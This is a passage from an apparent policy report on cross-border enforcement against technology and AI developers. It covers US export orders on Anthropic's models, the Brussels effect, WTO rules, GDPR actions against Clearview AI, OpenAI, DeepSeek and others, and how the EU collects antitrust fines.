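Few other governments could do this, because few countries have a essential supplier whose exports they can license. The Netherlands licenses exports by ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Restricting access also weakens later pressure, because a developer that loses American chips has a strong reason to switch to Chinese ones. After it switches, an American licence affects it as little as a European recall affects a developer with no European customers.

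### When the home state imposes the condition

The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 used the same body of law against an American company, so the Commerce Department did not need to control a market or an input. Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable for everyone, so customers in Paris and Seoul also lost access. The US government began restoring access at home, clearing Mythos 5 for certain American organisations by 27 June (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026)), and both models were back on 1 July.

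Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about relying on American technology. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* treated it as the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warning about. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

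The home state thus decided within three weeks who in the world could use a model. The EU, a market of about 450 million people, took more than three months after an offer of access to get it for a single agency. A developer can leave a foreign market, but to leave its home state it would have to move its staff, computers and headquarters, and export law could stop it from taking the model.

### Does Europe set the rules for everyone?

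Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the EU often regulates the whole world just by regulating its own market. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she explains that this happens under five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator capable, and its rules strict. The rules must protect people who can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, rather than target capital, which might leave. And the company must find it impractical or too expensive to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. If all five hold, the company follows the European rule everywhere, even though no law outside Europe requires it to.

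Apple's iPhones illustrate the last condition. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put a USB-C port on new iPhones worldwide, since making two designs would have complicated production. But when the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them only on iPhones in the EU. Software can detect where a user is, and Apple wanted to keep its commissions in other countries.

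Similarly, an AI developer can follow a European rule everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or leave the European market. It will normally choose whichever costs least. The figures below are invented for a developer that earns €600 million a year in Europe and would lose that by leaving.

| European rule | Yearly cost of following it everywhere | Yearly cost of a European version | Cheapest choice |
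|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images | €1 million | €5 million | Follow it everywhere |
| Remove a popular feature | €200 million | €5 million | European version |
| Leave certain data out of training | €100 million | €500 million | Follow it everywhere |

The feature is easy to switch off in Europe but expensive to give up worldwide. The rule on training data instead encourages the developer to comply everywhere, because a separate European version would require training a second model. If complying everywhere cost €700 million and a second model cost as much, the developer would leave the European market.

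The Brussels effect should be strongest for duties that shape a model during training or apply to the whole company, such as protecting the weights from theft. It should be weak for limits on what a chatbot may discuss, since a developer can quickly add a filter for one country. This pattern suits safety regulators, who care most about the model itself. But the training and company-wide duties are also the most expensive to obey, so they are the most likely to make a developer withhold a model.

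In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted that large American technology companies would follow parts of the AI Act worldwide, especially for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Nobody can check this prediction yet because, as Cornelißen notes, the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The delay also casts some doubt on whether the EU meets Bradford's condition that the regulator be willing to keep its rules strict.

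It is also hard to tell how much the EU has changed the safety procedures of companies that develop general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to assess risks again after serious incidents. Each company uses one set of safety procedures for all its customers, so Americans benefit too. But both had published safety policies before the code existed, and California now requires something similar. The EU may only have made existing procedures more detailed and harder to abandon.

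### How a condition on sale reaches training

A state that controls only the sale of a model can still set conditions on how the developer made it. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and its preamble applies this to models trained anywhere. An American developer that lawfully copied a French novel in Virginia could therefore have trouble selling its model in France if it ignored the author's refusal to let AI companies use the book.

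The Commission reads the duties on systemic risk just as broadly. It told Soares that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This constrains how a developer trains a model that it later sells in Europe, because the developer knows during training that it will have to explain its choices, and it can't go back and run a safety test that it skipped a year earlier.

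But the state has no sale to refuse if the developer uses a model only internally, or if the model causes harm during testing.

Legislators could widen the condition by allowing a company to sell any model only if it applies set safeguards to all its models, including unreleased ones. The FDA similarly considers the factory as well as the drug when it checks imports at the border. A developer with large European sales would have to take such a law seriously. But the law would reach much further into conduct abroad than the AI Act does, and a developer that kept its best model for internal use might leave the European market rather than accept inspection.

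### What trade law allows

Governments have promised in trade agreements not to close their markets arbitrarily. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, technical requirements for goods must not restrict trade more than necessary, and a country that has opened a service sector to foreign companies may not treat them worse than its own. Whether an AI model is a good or a service is unsettled, but under either set of rules a safety condition is easier to defend if it applies equally to domestic developers. As written, the AI Act applies equally, since it covers the French developer Mistral as well as OpenAI.

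The United States lost a case on this point to Antigua, which complained in 2003 about American bans on online gambling from abroad. The WTO's judges accepted that the bans protected public morals, but ruled against the United States because it had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate, up to a value of $21 million a year, by suspending protection for American intellectual property, but the United States kept its bans.

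The chip rules raise a different problem, because WTO law generally forbids restrictions on exports of goods. The United States relies on an exception for national security, which it says each country may interpret for itself. China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022. Even if China won, the ruling might not help it, because the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

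## What happened when data protection authorities acted against foreign AI companies?

Data protection authorities were trying to enforce their rules against foreign AI companies before the EU's AI Office existed. The GDPR covers a company with no office in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. An authority can fine such a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to stop using people's data. Some companies have ignored the authorities' decisions for years, while others have changed their products within weeks.

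### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells facial recognition to police forces and security agencies. Its software copies photographs of faces from public websites and turns each face into numbers a computer can compare. A police officer who uploads a picture of a suspect gets back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The company does not ask the people in the photographs for consent.

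Four EU authorities have fined Clearview AI. The Italian authority was the first, fining it €20 million on 10 February 2022. It also banned Clearview from collecting more images of people in Italy and ordered it to delete the ones it had and appoint a representative in the EU, according to *Facial recognition* (2022), a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities. The Greek authority imposed another €20 million fine and similar orders on 13 July 2022 (EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022)).

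France imposed its own €20 million fine on 17 October 2022 and gave Clearview two months to prove that it had stopped. The company sent nothing, so the French authority added a €5.2 million penalty on 13 April 2023 (EDPB's *Facial recognition*, 2023). The Netherlands imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in a decision dated 16 May 2024 (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). The Dutch authority announced the fine that September and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued (Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*).

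These sums total €95.7 million, or €100.8 million with the maximum Dutch penalty. Austria's authority also found against Clearview. It did not fine the company but told it to delete one complainant's data and appoint a representative (IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*).

Clearview had not paid any of this by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. The Greek authorities could not deliver their decision. The foreign ministry sent it to the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company had collected it, according to an internal note from September 2024. Italy also tried its consulate but got no reply, and its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. Failed delivery could also cause trouble in American courts, which expect a foreign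 authority to have given the defendant proper notice.

The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not start collecting the fine because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. Two sources said the authority had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight, and an official called this a strategy of "name and shame". The authority had not expected Clearview to pay, so the fact that the fine remains unpaid does not mean the authority misjudged what it could collect.

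Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no place of business or customers in the EU. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)). The company did not object to the decision in time, so it lost the right to appeal. This had no immediate consequence because Clearview had no assets in Europe to seize.

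### Did Clearview stop?

Clearview apparently kept collecting images of faces. Its database held about 10 billion images when the Italian authority decided its case. By October 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that had filed some of the original complaints.

Part of the difficulty is technical. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's former chief executive, said that a photograph from the internet does not reveal whether the person is French, so the company could not delete the data of French residents. Solomon sees a contradiction here, because Clearview told the Hamburg authority in another case that it had deleted certain data, but deleting one known complainant's data is much easier than finding everyone in a country. If Ton-That is right, Clearview could fully obey a French deletion order only by giving up a large part of its database. AI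 developers could make a similar argument, since it is hard to remove the data of one country's citizens from a model already trained on it.

European regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the software, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they face fines if they use it. Journalists found that people in the EU could apparently reach the tool only through a VPN. The authorities may have helped to close the European market to Clearview, but the company could also have left because of bad publicity after the *New York Times* exposed it in 2020.

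Court cases in the United States had more effect on Clearview. In May 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric data law by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $51.75 million. That estimate values the whole company at $225 million. The European fines total nearly half that amount, so Clearview would have struggled to pay them even if it had been willing.

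### Pursuing the managers

After the fines failed, the Dutch authority began investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. To be liable, the directors must know of the violations, have the authority to stop them, and consciously accept them (PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*). The authority was also looking into arrest warrants for directors who enter the EU, and said it would press for new legislation if no existing remedy worked (Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024)). The authority could not switch off Clearview's servers because they are all outside the EU.

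On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria did so in section 63 of its data protection act. The complaint only asks prosecutors to act, so PPC Land's headline about "criminal charges" overstates what happened. Nothing public suggests that prosecutors have since charged anyone.

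### The British case

Britain is the only place in Europe where Clearview has fought its fine in court. In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the commissioner had no jurisdiction. By then Clearview was selling only to foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal thought this work fell outside data protection law.

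The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. According to the tribunal's official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), automatically collecting and sorting people's images counts as monitoring their behaviour if someone may later use the images to profile them, even if no human watches them. A foreign company also falls under the law if its processing relates to monitoring that its customers carry out. Clearview had argued that regulating its work for foreign governments would violate comity, but the tribunal held that the exclusion in the GDPR was much narrower than Clearview's argument implied.

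Clearview got permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not given judgment by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes three disputed points: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign governments is exempt. Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the commissioner, says the company must lose if the judges find against it on the first point.

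Clearview AI also argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That may explain why it is paying lawyers to contest an order that Britain would find hard to enforce. A final ruling against it could discourage customers and investors or support similar claims elsewhere.

If the commissioner wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. If the tribunal upholds the fine, Britain would then face the problem Greece and Italy already have of collecting money from a company in New York. More than four years of litigation have so far decided only whether British law applies, and that decision is under appeal.

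### The fine that prompted a study

Locatefamily.com publishes people's addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge, to help lost relatives and old friends find them. Some people had difficulty getting their details removed because the company had nobody in the EU to contact. On 12 May 2021 the Dutch authority announced a €525,000 fine for failing to appoint an EU representative (Dutch Data Protection Authority, *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com*, 2021). It also threatened a further €20,000 for every two weeks the company delayed the appointment, up to €120,000.

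More than two years later, the Dutch authority still did not know how to collect the money. In November 2023 the European Data Protection Board commissioned Kastlová to study enforcement outside the EU, using Locatefamily.com as the practical example. The board's "key question" was which legal options the Dutch authority had for collecting its fine. The board also asked whether the authority could investigate on American soil, whether it mattered if a breach counted as criminal or civil, and whether American privacy laws would help. Kastlová concluded that American courts would very probably refuse to enforce the fine, which left the authority with few ways to collect it.

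Complying would have cost Locatefamily.com far less than Clearview, since it only had to pay a representative and could have left its site unchanged. The low cost was evidently not enough to make the company comply when refusing had no consequences. The AI Act's duty to appoint a representative has the same weakness, because a developer that plans to ignore the regulator can ignore this duty too.

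### OpenAI in Italy

On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

The authority then published its conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and an age confirmation step for Italian users. Most of these changes cost OpenAI little, and none required it to retrain its models.

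OpenAI's revenue in Italy was too small to explain why it complied so fast. When the authority later fined the company €15 million, OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of around €750,000. It had far more to lose in future sales across Europe, where other authorities were watching the Italian case. A company with little local income may therefore still obey if it expects that income to grow.

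Italy's data protection authority decided on the fine in November 2024, for breaches around ChatGPT's launch. The Court of Rome later annulled it without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the EU country where a company has its main establishment leads on cases that affect several countries. OpenAI's Irish establishment had already gained recognition in February 2024, and the court held that Ireland's authority had become the lead and Italy's could no longer act.

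*Establish, Then Escape*, an analysis of the judgment on the European Law Blog, disputes this reasoning. The Italian authority had kept the breaches it considered finished and sent Ireland the one that was continuing, but the court treated them all alike. The Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. Ireland may therefore have no power over the finished breaches either, in which case no authority can punish them.

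The court's approach has some merit, since the one-stop shop exists to spare companies conflicting decisions about the same conduct. But a developer could launch from abroad, wait for the investigations, and then escape the authorities investigating it by opening an office in Dublin shortly before the first fine. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are less exposed to this because only the Commission enforces them, so a developer can't change its regulator by opening an office.

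### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, responded very differently to two regulators within a few weeks. The Italian authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

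The order had limited effect. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website remained reachable at first. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, which anyone in Italy could still download and run. According to *Establish, Then Escape*, a dozen European authorities are investigating the company separately, because it has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. Under the Court of Rome's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat any pending fine by setting up an EU establishment in time.

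South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also sent DeepSeek questions at the end of January. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. On 15 February it suspended new downloads at the commission's recommendation, though existing users kept their access. The commission found that the app had sent users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers, rewrote its privacy policy and let users keep their prompts out of training. The app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April, and the company paid no fine.

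Outsiders can't be sure why DeepSeek treated the two countries differently. The Korean commission gave the company time to negotiate, while the Italian authority issued its order two days after its first letter. DeepSeek may also have learned from the Italian case that denying jurisdiction didn't help. In January 2026, another Italian regulator, the competition and consumer protection authority, closed a case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

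In June 2025, the Berlin data protection authority tried a different method by reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. DeepSeek had not responded to a request to withdraw the app from Germany or meet the GDPR's rules on sending data to China. Apple and Google, which both have large European businesses, then had to decide whether to remove the app.

### Companies with an Irish office

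Many American and Chinese technology companies run their European business through an Irish subsidiary, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is usually their lead authority. In August 2024 it asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's AI company xAI. X agreed within days to suspend doing so, and in September it made the commitment permanent for the posts it had used between May and August. The commission obtained this without a fine, through the Irish courts, from a company with an office in Dublin.

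Fines take much longer. Under Irish law they become payable only after a court has confirmed them, and an appeal postpones that. The commission publishes a list of its fines with the status of each. Adding up the entries in Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, last updated on 20 April 2026, gives these totals:

| Status | Amount | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|
| Under appeal | €4,018.05 million | 99.5% |
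| Collected | €20.08 million | 0.5% |
| Awaiting a court's confirmation | €0.13 million | Less than 0.01% |
| Confirmed but refused | None listed | 0% |

The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported similar totals in January, but "owed" is misleading because almost none of the money is payable yet. According to the commission's own list, companies and public bodies have paid every fine that has reached the collection stage. Meta's €17 million and Twitter's €450,000 make up 87% of what Ireland has collected. The rest came mostly from Irish banks, health bodies and councils.

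Fines on TikTok, LinkedIn, Meta and Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp make up nearly all of the money under appeal. The oldest of these fines, €225 million for WhatsApp, dates from August 2021. Assuming 3% interest, the companies earn about €120 million for each year they delay paying €4 billion. Courts may reduce or annul some of the fines, as the Court of Rome did with OpenAI's. In September 2026 the commission fined Google €403 million (Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026)), which the April totals do not include.

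Collection rates alone can mislead, because fines go unpaid for different reasons. Ireland has collected 0.5% of its fines, and the four countries that fined Clearview have collected nothing. But Meta is contesting its fines in the Irish courts and has a subsidiary there that would have to pay if it lost, while Clearview let the deadlines pass and ignored the fines. The Irish record is also weak evidence about enforcement abroad, because the companies fined are mostly Irish subsidiaries that the local courts can reach.

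A company may also change its conduct long before it pays a fine. In 2023, Meta changed its legal basis for personalised advertising twice, after an Irish decision that fined it €390 million and a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. It was still appealing the fine when it made both changes.

### Comparing the cases

| Company and place | Local establishment | Local income | Sanction | Paid? | Conduct changed? |
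|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, EU | None | None, it says | €95.7 million, bans and deletion orders | No | Collection apparently continued |
| Clearview AI, UK | None | None known | £7.5 million and a deletion order | No, under appeal | Apparently not |
| Locatefamily.com, Netherlands | None | None known | €525,000 | Not by late 2023 | Not known |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | None | Small | Order to stop processing data | No fine | Yes, within a month |
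| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | Ireland | Not known | €15 million | Annulled | Earlier changes only |
| DeepSeek, Italy | None | Not known | Order to stop processing data | No fine | App left the stores |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | None, but appointed an agent | Not known | Suspension of downloads | No fine | Yes, within three months |
| X, Ireland | Yes | Yes | Court case over Grok | No fine | Yes, within days |
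| Meta and WhatsApp, Ireland | Yes | Yes | About €2.85 billion | €17 million, the rest under appeal | In part |

Clearview's case proves that a company with nothing in Europe can ignore several authorities for years, but six corporate groups are too few to estimate how often foreign companies comply. They also aren't a random sample, since a company that quietly answers a regulator's letter seldom makes the news.

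The cases also make it hard to separate the possible reasons for compliance. Meta and X had both an office and income in Europe, so it is unclear which mattered more. OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in South Korea had no local establishment and, as far as is known, little local income, yet both changed their products. They wanted more local users, and the changes were fairly cheap. Clearview, by contrast, wanted no European customers, and compliance threatened its main product.

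An AI safety regulator may not get the results that Italy got from OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI added a privacy notice and an age check within a few weeks, but no data protection authority has yet tried to make a foreign company do anything as costly as delaying a model or protecting its weights better.

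## Do foreign companies pay antitrust fines, and why?

Large foreign companies generally pay the European Commission's antitrust fines if they lose in court, although the court case can take eight years or more. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids companies from fixing prices with rivals or abusing a dominant market position. The Commission would collect an AI Act fine in much the same way, so the antitrust record is the best available guide to how a large AI developer would respond to one.

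### How the Commission collects a fine

Commission fines are enforceable in every member state under Article 299 of the EU's main treaty, and a company normally has three months to pay. An appeal does not postpone the deadline, but the EU's *Financial Regulation* lets a company that appeals either pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee, usually a bank's promise to pay if the company loses.

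A bank guarantee largely solves the problem of collecting fines from abroad. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt guarantees a Californian company's fine. If the company loses its appeal and refuses to pay, the Commission can claim the money from the bank, whose assets and licence are in Europe. The bank then has to recover the money from the company.

If a company provides a bank guarantee instead of paying a fine immediately, the fine carries interest at the European Central Bank's main rate at the time of the decision plus 1.5 percentage points. If the company neither pays nor provides a guarantee, the rate is 3.5 points above the central bank's. The central bank's rate was zero when the Commission fined Google over its Android operating system in July 2018, so a guarantee cost Google 1.5% a year in interest, plus the guarantor's fee. The courts eventually upheld €4.125 billion of the fine, on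 which the interest is about €62 million a year. Google could therefore put off paying for nearly eight years for less than €500 million in interest.

None of this helps much against a company with no European assets, because it can appeal without having paid or found a guarantee.

Fines under Article 101 of the AI Act share these features because the Commission imposes them. The rules on guarantees and interest apply beyond antitrust, and the Commission accounts for competition fines and its other fines on companies in the same way. National authorities also impose fines over AI systems, but each country collects those under its own law.

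### When the parent company has to pay

*Sumal* concerned a subsidiary's liability for its parent's conduct, but parents are more often liable for their subsidiaries' conduct. Both rules follow from competition law's concept of an "undertaking", an economic unit that may consist of several companies. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that if a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Commission may presume that it controls the subsidiary's conduct. The parent is then liable for the fine unless it proves that the subsidiary acted independently. The maximum fine is 10% of the whole group's turnover.

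This rule can also apply to investors. In 2014 the Commission held Goldman Sachs jointly liable for €37.3 million of a fine on Prysmian, an Italian cable maker that one of the bank's funds had owned during part of a cartel. Goldman Sachs argued that it was only a financial investor, but it lost its final appeal in 2021, partly because it had controlled all the voting rights even when it didn't hold all the shares.

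In the Android case, the Commission held Google's parent, Alphabet, jointly liable for part of the fine, according to Willkie (2026). Alphabet was not liable for the whole fine because it did not exist until 2015, several years after the conduct began.

The AI Act does not clearly adopt this concept for general-purpose models, because Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover. Suppose a group with a turnover of €300 billion puts its AI models in a subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million. The maximum fine is €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, but €9 billion if the whole group's does. The Commission could point out that the Court of Justice uses the group's turnover to set the ceiling for GDPR fines, but the GDPR's preamble refers expressly to the competition law concept. Legislators could remove the doubt by including a similar reference in Article 101.

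### The Intel and Google cases

The Commission's largest cases against American technology companies show how much of a fine can change on appeal.

| Case | Original fine | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, computer chips, 2009 | €1.06 billion | Annulled in 2022, partly replaced by a €376 million fine, which a court cut to €237 million |
| Google Shopping, 2017 | €2.42 billion | Upheld in 2024 and paid |
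| Google Android, 2018 | €4.34 billion | Cut to €4.125 billion in 2022, upheld in 2026 |
| Google AdSense, 2019 | €1.49 billion | Annulled by the EU's General Court in 2024 |
| Google advertising technology, 2025 | €2.95 billion | Google said it would appeal |
| Google Search and Play Store, 2026 | €890 million | Open to appeal |

Intel paid its fine provisionally in 2009 while it appealed. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in January 2022 because the Commission had not properly shown that Intel's rebates to computer makers could shut out a rival. The Commission returned the money. Intel then claimed about €593 million in interest, and the Commission eventually paid about €516 million.

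In 2023 the Commission fined Intel again, this time €376 million, for paying to delay or restrict products with a rival's chips, the part of its conduct that the court had not cleared. In 2024 the Commission wrote off €684 million, the difference between the original fine and the new one. Intel's provisional payment therefore did not mean that it accepted the decision.

Other companies have recovered interest too. *Airlines, others received millions of euros in EU fine interest settlements* (Comte, 2025) reported that the Commission paid €53.6 million in the first five months of 2025 to nine companies whose fines the courts had annulled or reduced. Singapore Airlines Cargo received €19.5 million and Cathay Pacific €17.9 million. These payments give foreign companies a reason to trust the procedure, since they can pay a fine now and recover the money with interest if they win.

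Google's three fines from 2017 to 2019 came to more than $8 billion, according to AP (2026). Google gave bank guarantees for them instead of cash. In the Shopping case, the European Commission found that Google had favoured its own price comparison service in search results. Google lost its last appeal in September 2024, and Alphabet reported paying about $3 billion, including seven years of interest.

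The Android case concerned contracts that required phone manufacturers to install Google's search app and Chrome browser to get its app store. The General Court threw out the part of the decision on revenue-sharing agreements and recalculated the fine, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026). On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal, which ended the case (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026)).

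Three weeks later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, despite looming American tariffs. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

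### How much the Commission has collected

Official figures suggest that outright refusal to pay is uncommon. The European Commission's *Consolidated annual accounts of the European Union for the financial year 2025* (2026) lists the fines on companies still outstanding at the end of each year, mostly because of appeals. The fourth row below is the first row minus the second and third.

| Fines on companies, € million | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
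|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 12,247 | 15,604 |
| Provisionally paid | 2,161 | 2,823 |
| Covered by a guarantee | 7,091 | 10,729 |
| Neither paid nor guaranteed | 2,995 | 2,052 |
| Written down | 934 | 1,817 |

At the end of 2025, the Commission held cash or a guarantee for 87% of the total outstanding fines. It had written down 12%, which includes both fines it does not expect to recover and fines that the courts have reduced, so the share of bad debts is probably lower. Bad debts are an even smaller share of all fines the Commission has ever imposed, because paid fines drop out of the outstanding total while bad debts can stay in it for years.

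The sum written down almost doubled in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from old cases in which Britain, as a former EU member, is still entitled to a share of the fines, so it does not point to a new wave of refusals to pay. The accounts do not name the companies, so outsiders can't tell how many were insolvent and how many were beyond the reach of enforcement.

New fines on companies came to €4.8 billion in 2025. Google's advertising technology fine was about three-fifths of this, so one company's decision to pay or refuse can change the overall collection rate substantially. The Commission also loses money for reasons unrelated to collection. In 2024 it dropped a €432 million fine on Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company that had completed its purchase of the cancer-test maker Grail without permission. The Court of Justice had ruled that the Commission had no authority to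 review the merger.

### Companies with little to sell in Europe, or little money

The European Commission has fined some cartel members that had no European sales of the product in question. In 2007 it fined a group of European and Japanese companies €750 million over gas-insulated switchgear, heavy equipment that controls the flow of electricity in power grids. The companies had agreed to stay out of each other's home markets, so Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba were fined for agreeing not to sell in Europe. Both took the Commission to court rather than ignoring it, and Toshiba lost its last appeal only in 2017.

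Both companies sold many other products in Europe, from air conditioners to laptops. The Commission could have pursued that income if they had refused to pay, so their case is weak evidence about whether companies with no European business would pay. Such companies rarely appear in antitrust cases because a company that sells nothing in Europe seldom harms competition there.

Some companies could not afford their fines. The European Commission reduces a fine for inability to pay only if the full amount would make the company unviable and its assets worthless. When it fined 17 makers of bathroom fittings a total of €622 million in 2010, ten asked for such a reduction and five got one, of 25% or 50%. The Slovak chemicals company NCHZ applied for bankruptcy within months of a €19.6 million fine in 2009. NCHZ was based in the EU and the problem was its lack of money, so a treaty on enforcement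 abroad would not have helped the Commission.

### Fines in South Korea, India and Turkey

Smaller authorities also collect fines from foreign technology companies, even though they lack the EU's system of 27 countries enforcing one decision. In December 2016, South Korea's competition authority fined Qualcomm, an American chip designer, 1.03 trillion won (about $900 million) over its patent licences. Qualcomm paid in March 2017 and then fought the decision until the Korean Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023. Qualcomm had a great deal to lose in South Korea because Samsung and LG, two of the world's largest phone makers at the time, were based there and used its technology.

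India's competition authority fined Google 13.4 billion rupees (about $160 million) over Android in October 2022. A tribunal required Google to deposit 10% of the fine as a condition of its appeal. In January 2023, after the Supreme Court refused to suspend the authority's order, Google changed its Android licences in India. The tribunal upheld the fine that March, and Google paid within weeks.

Turkey's dispute with Google came closest to a breakdown. The Turkish competition authority fined Google 93 million lira, then about $15 million, in 2018 and told it to change its contracts with phone makers. In late 2019 the authority found the changes inadequate and added a daily penalty. Google then told its Turkish partners that it would not license its apps for new phones sold in the country. Early in 2020 Google offered further changes, and the authority accepted them and ended the penalty.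 Google kept its Turkish business, but its threat shows that a company may consider leaving a market because of an order, even if it could easily afford the fine.

### Does the law matter, or the size of the local business?

Whether foreign companies pay antitrust fines seems to depend more on how much business they do locally than on the details of the law. Large American companies have paid in the EU, South Korea and India, even though the latter two have quite different procedures from the EU. Clearview AI, which has no assets or customers in Europe, has ignored European data protection fines for years, although these, like antitrust fines, are enforceable where they are imposed.

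As with Meta and X in the data protection cases, it is hard to tell whether a company with a large local business pays to protect its sales or because the authorities could seize its assets. Still, the law probably affects when a company pays more than whether it pays. For example, a company that appeals must pay in cash or provide a guarantee, so the Commission seldom has to pursue a large company for payment afterwards.

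Antitrust fines also tend to be affordable because authorities base them on local sales. Under the Commission's guidelines, the starting amount is usually up to 30% of a company's yearly European sales of the product, multiplied by the number of years the conduct lasted. Suppose a cartel member sold €100 million a year for three years. At a rate of 20%, the starting amount would be €60 million. A typical extra charge for cartels, 20% of one year's sales, would bring the fine to €80 million, so the company would keep its customers for less than the value of one year's sales.

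The AI Act does not require the Commission to start from European sales when it sets a fine, though the Commission could choose to consider them. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a developer with most of its customers elsewhere could face a fine larger than everything it earns in Europe. Fines based on worldwide turnover have already led to a dispute in India, where Apple asked the Delhi High Court in November 2025 to strike down a rule that allows them in antitrust cases. Apple said the rule could expose it to a penalty of up to $38 billion.

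### Paying the fine without obeying the order

A company can also pay its fine and keep resisting the order that came with it. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for using its dominance in personal computers to gain ground in other software. It also ordered Microsoft to give rival makers of server software the technical information their products needed to work with Windows. Microsoft paid the fine that summer, but the dispute over the information lasted until October 2007.

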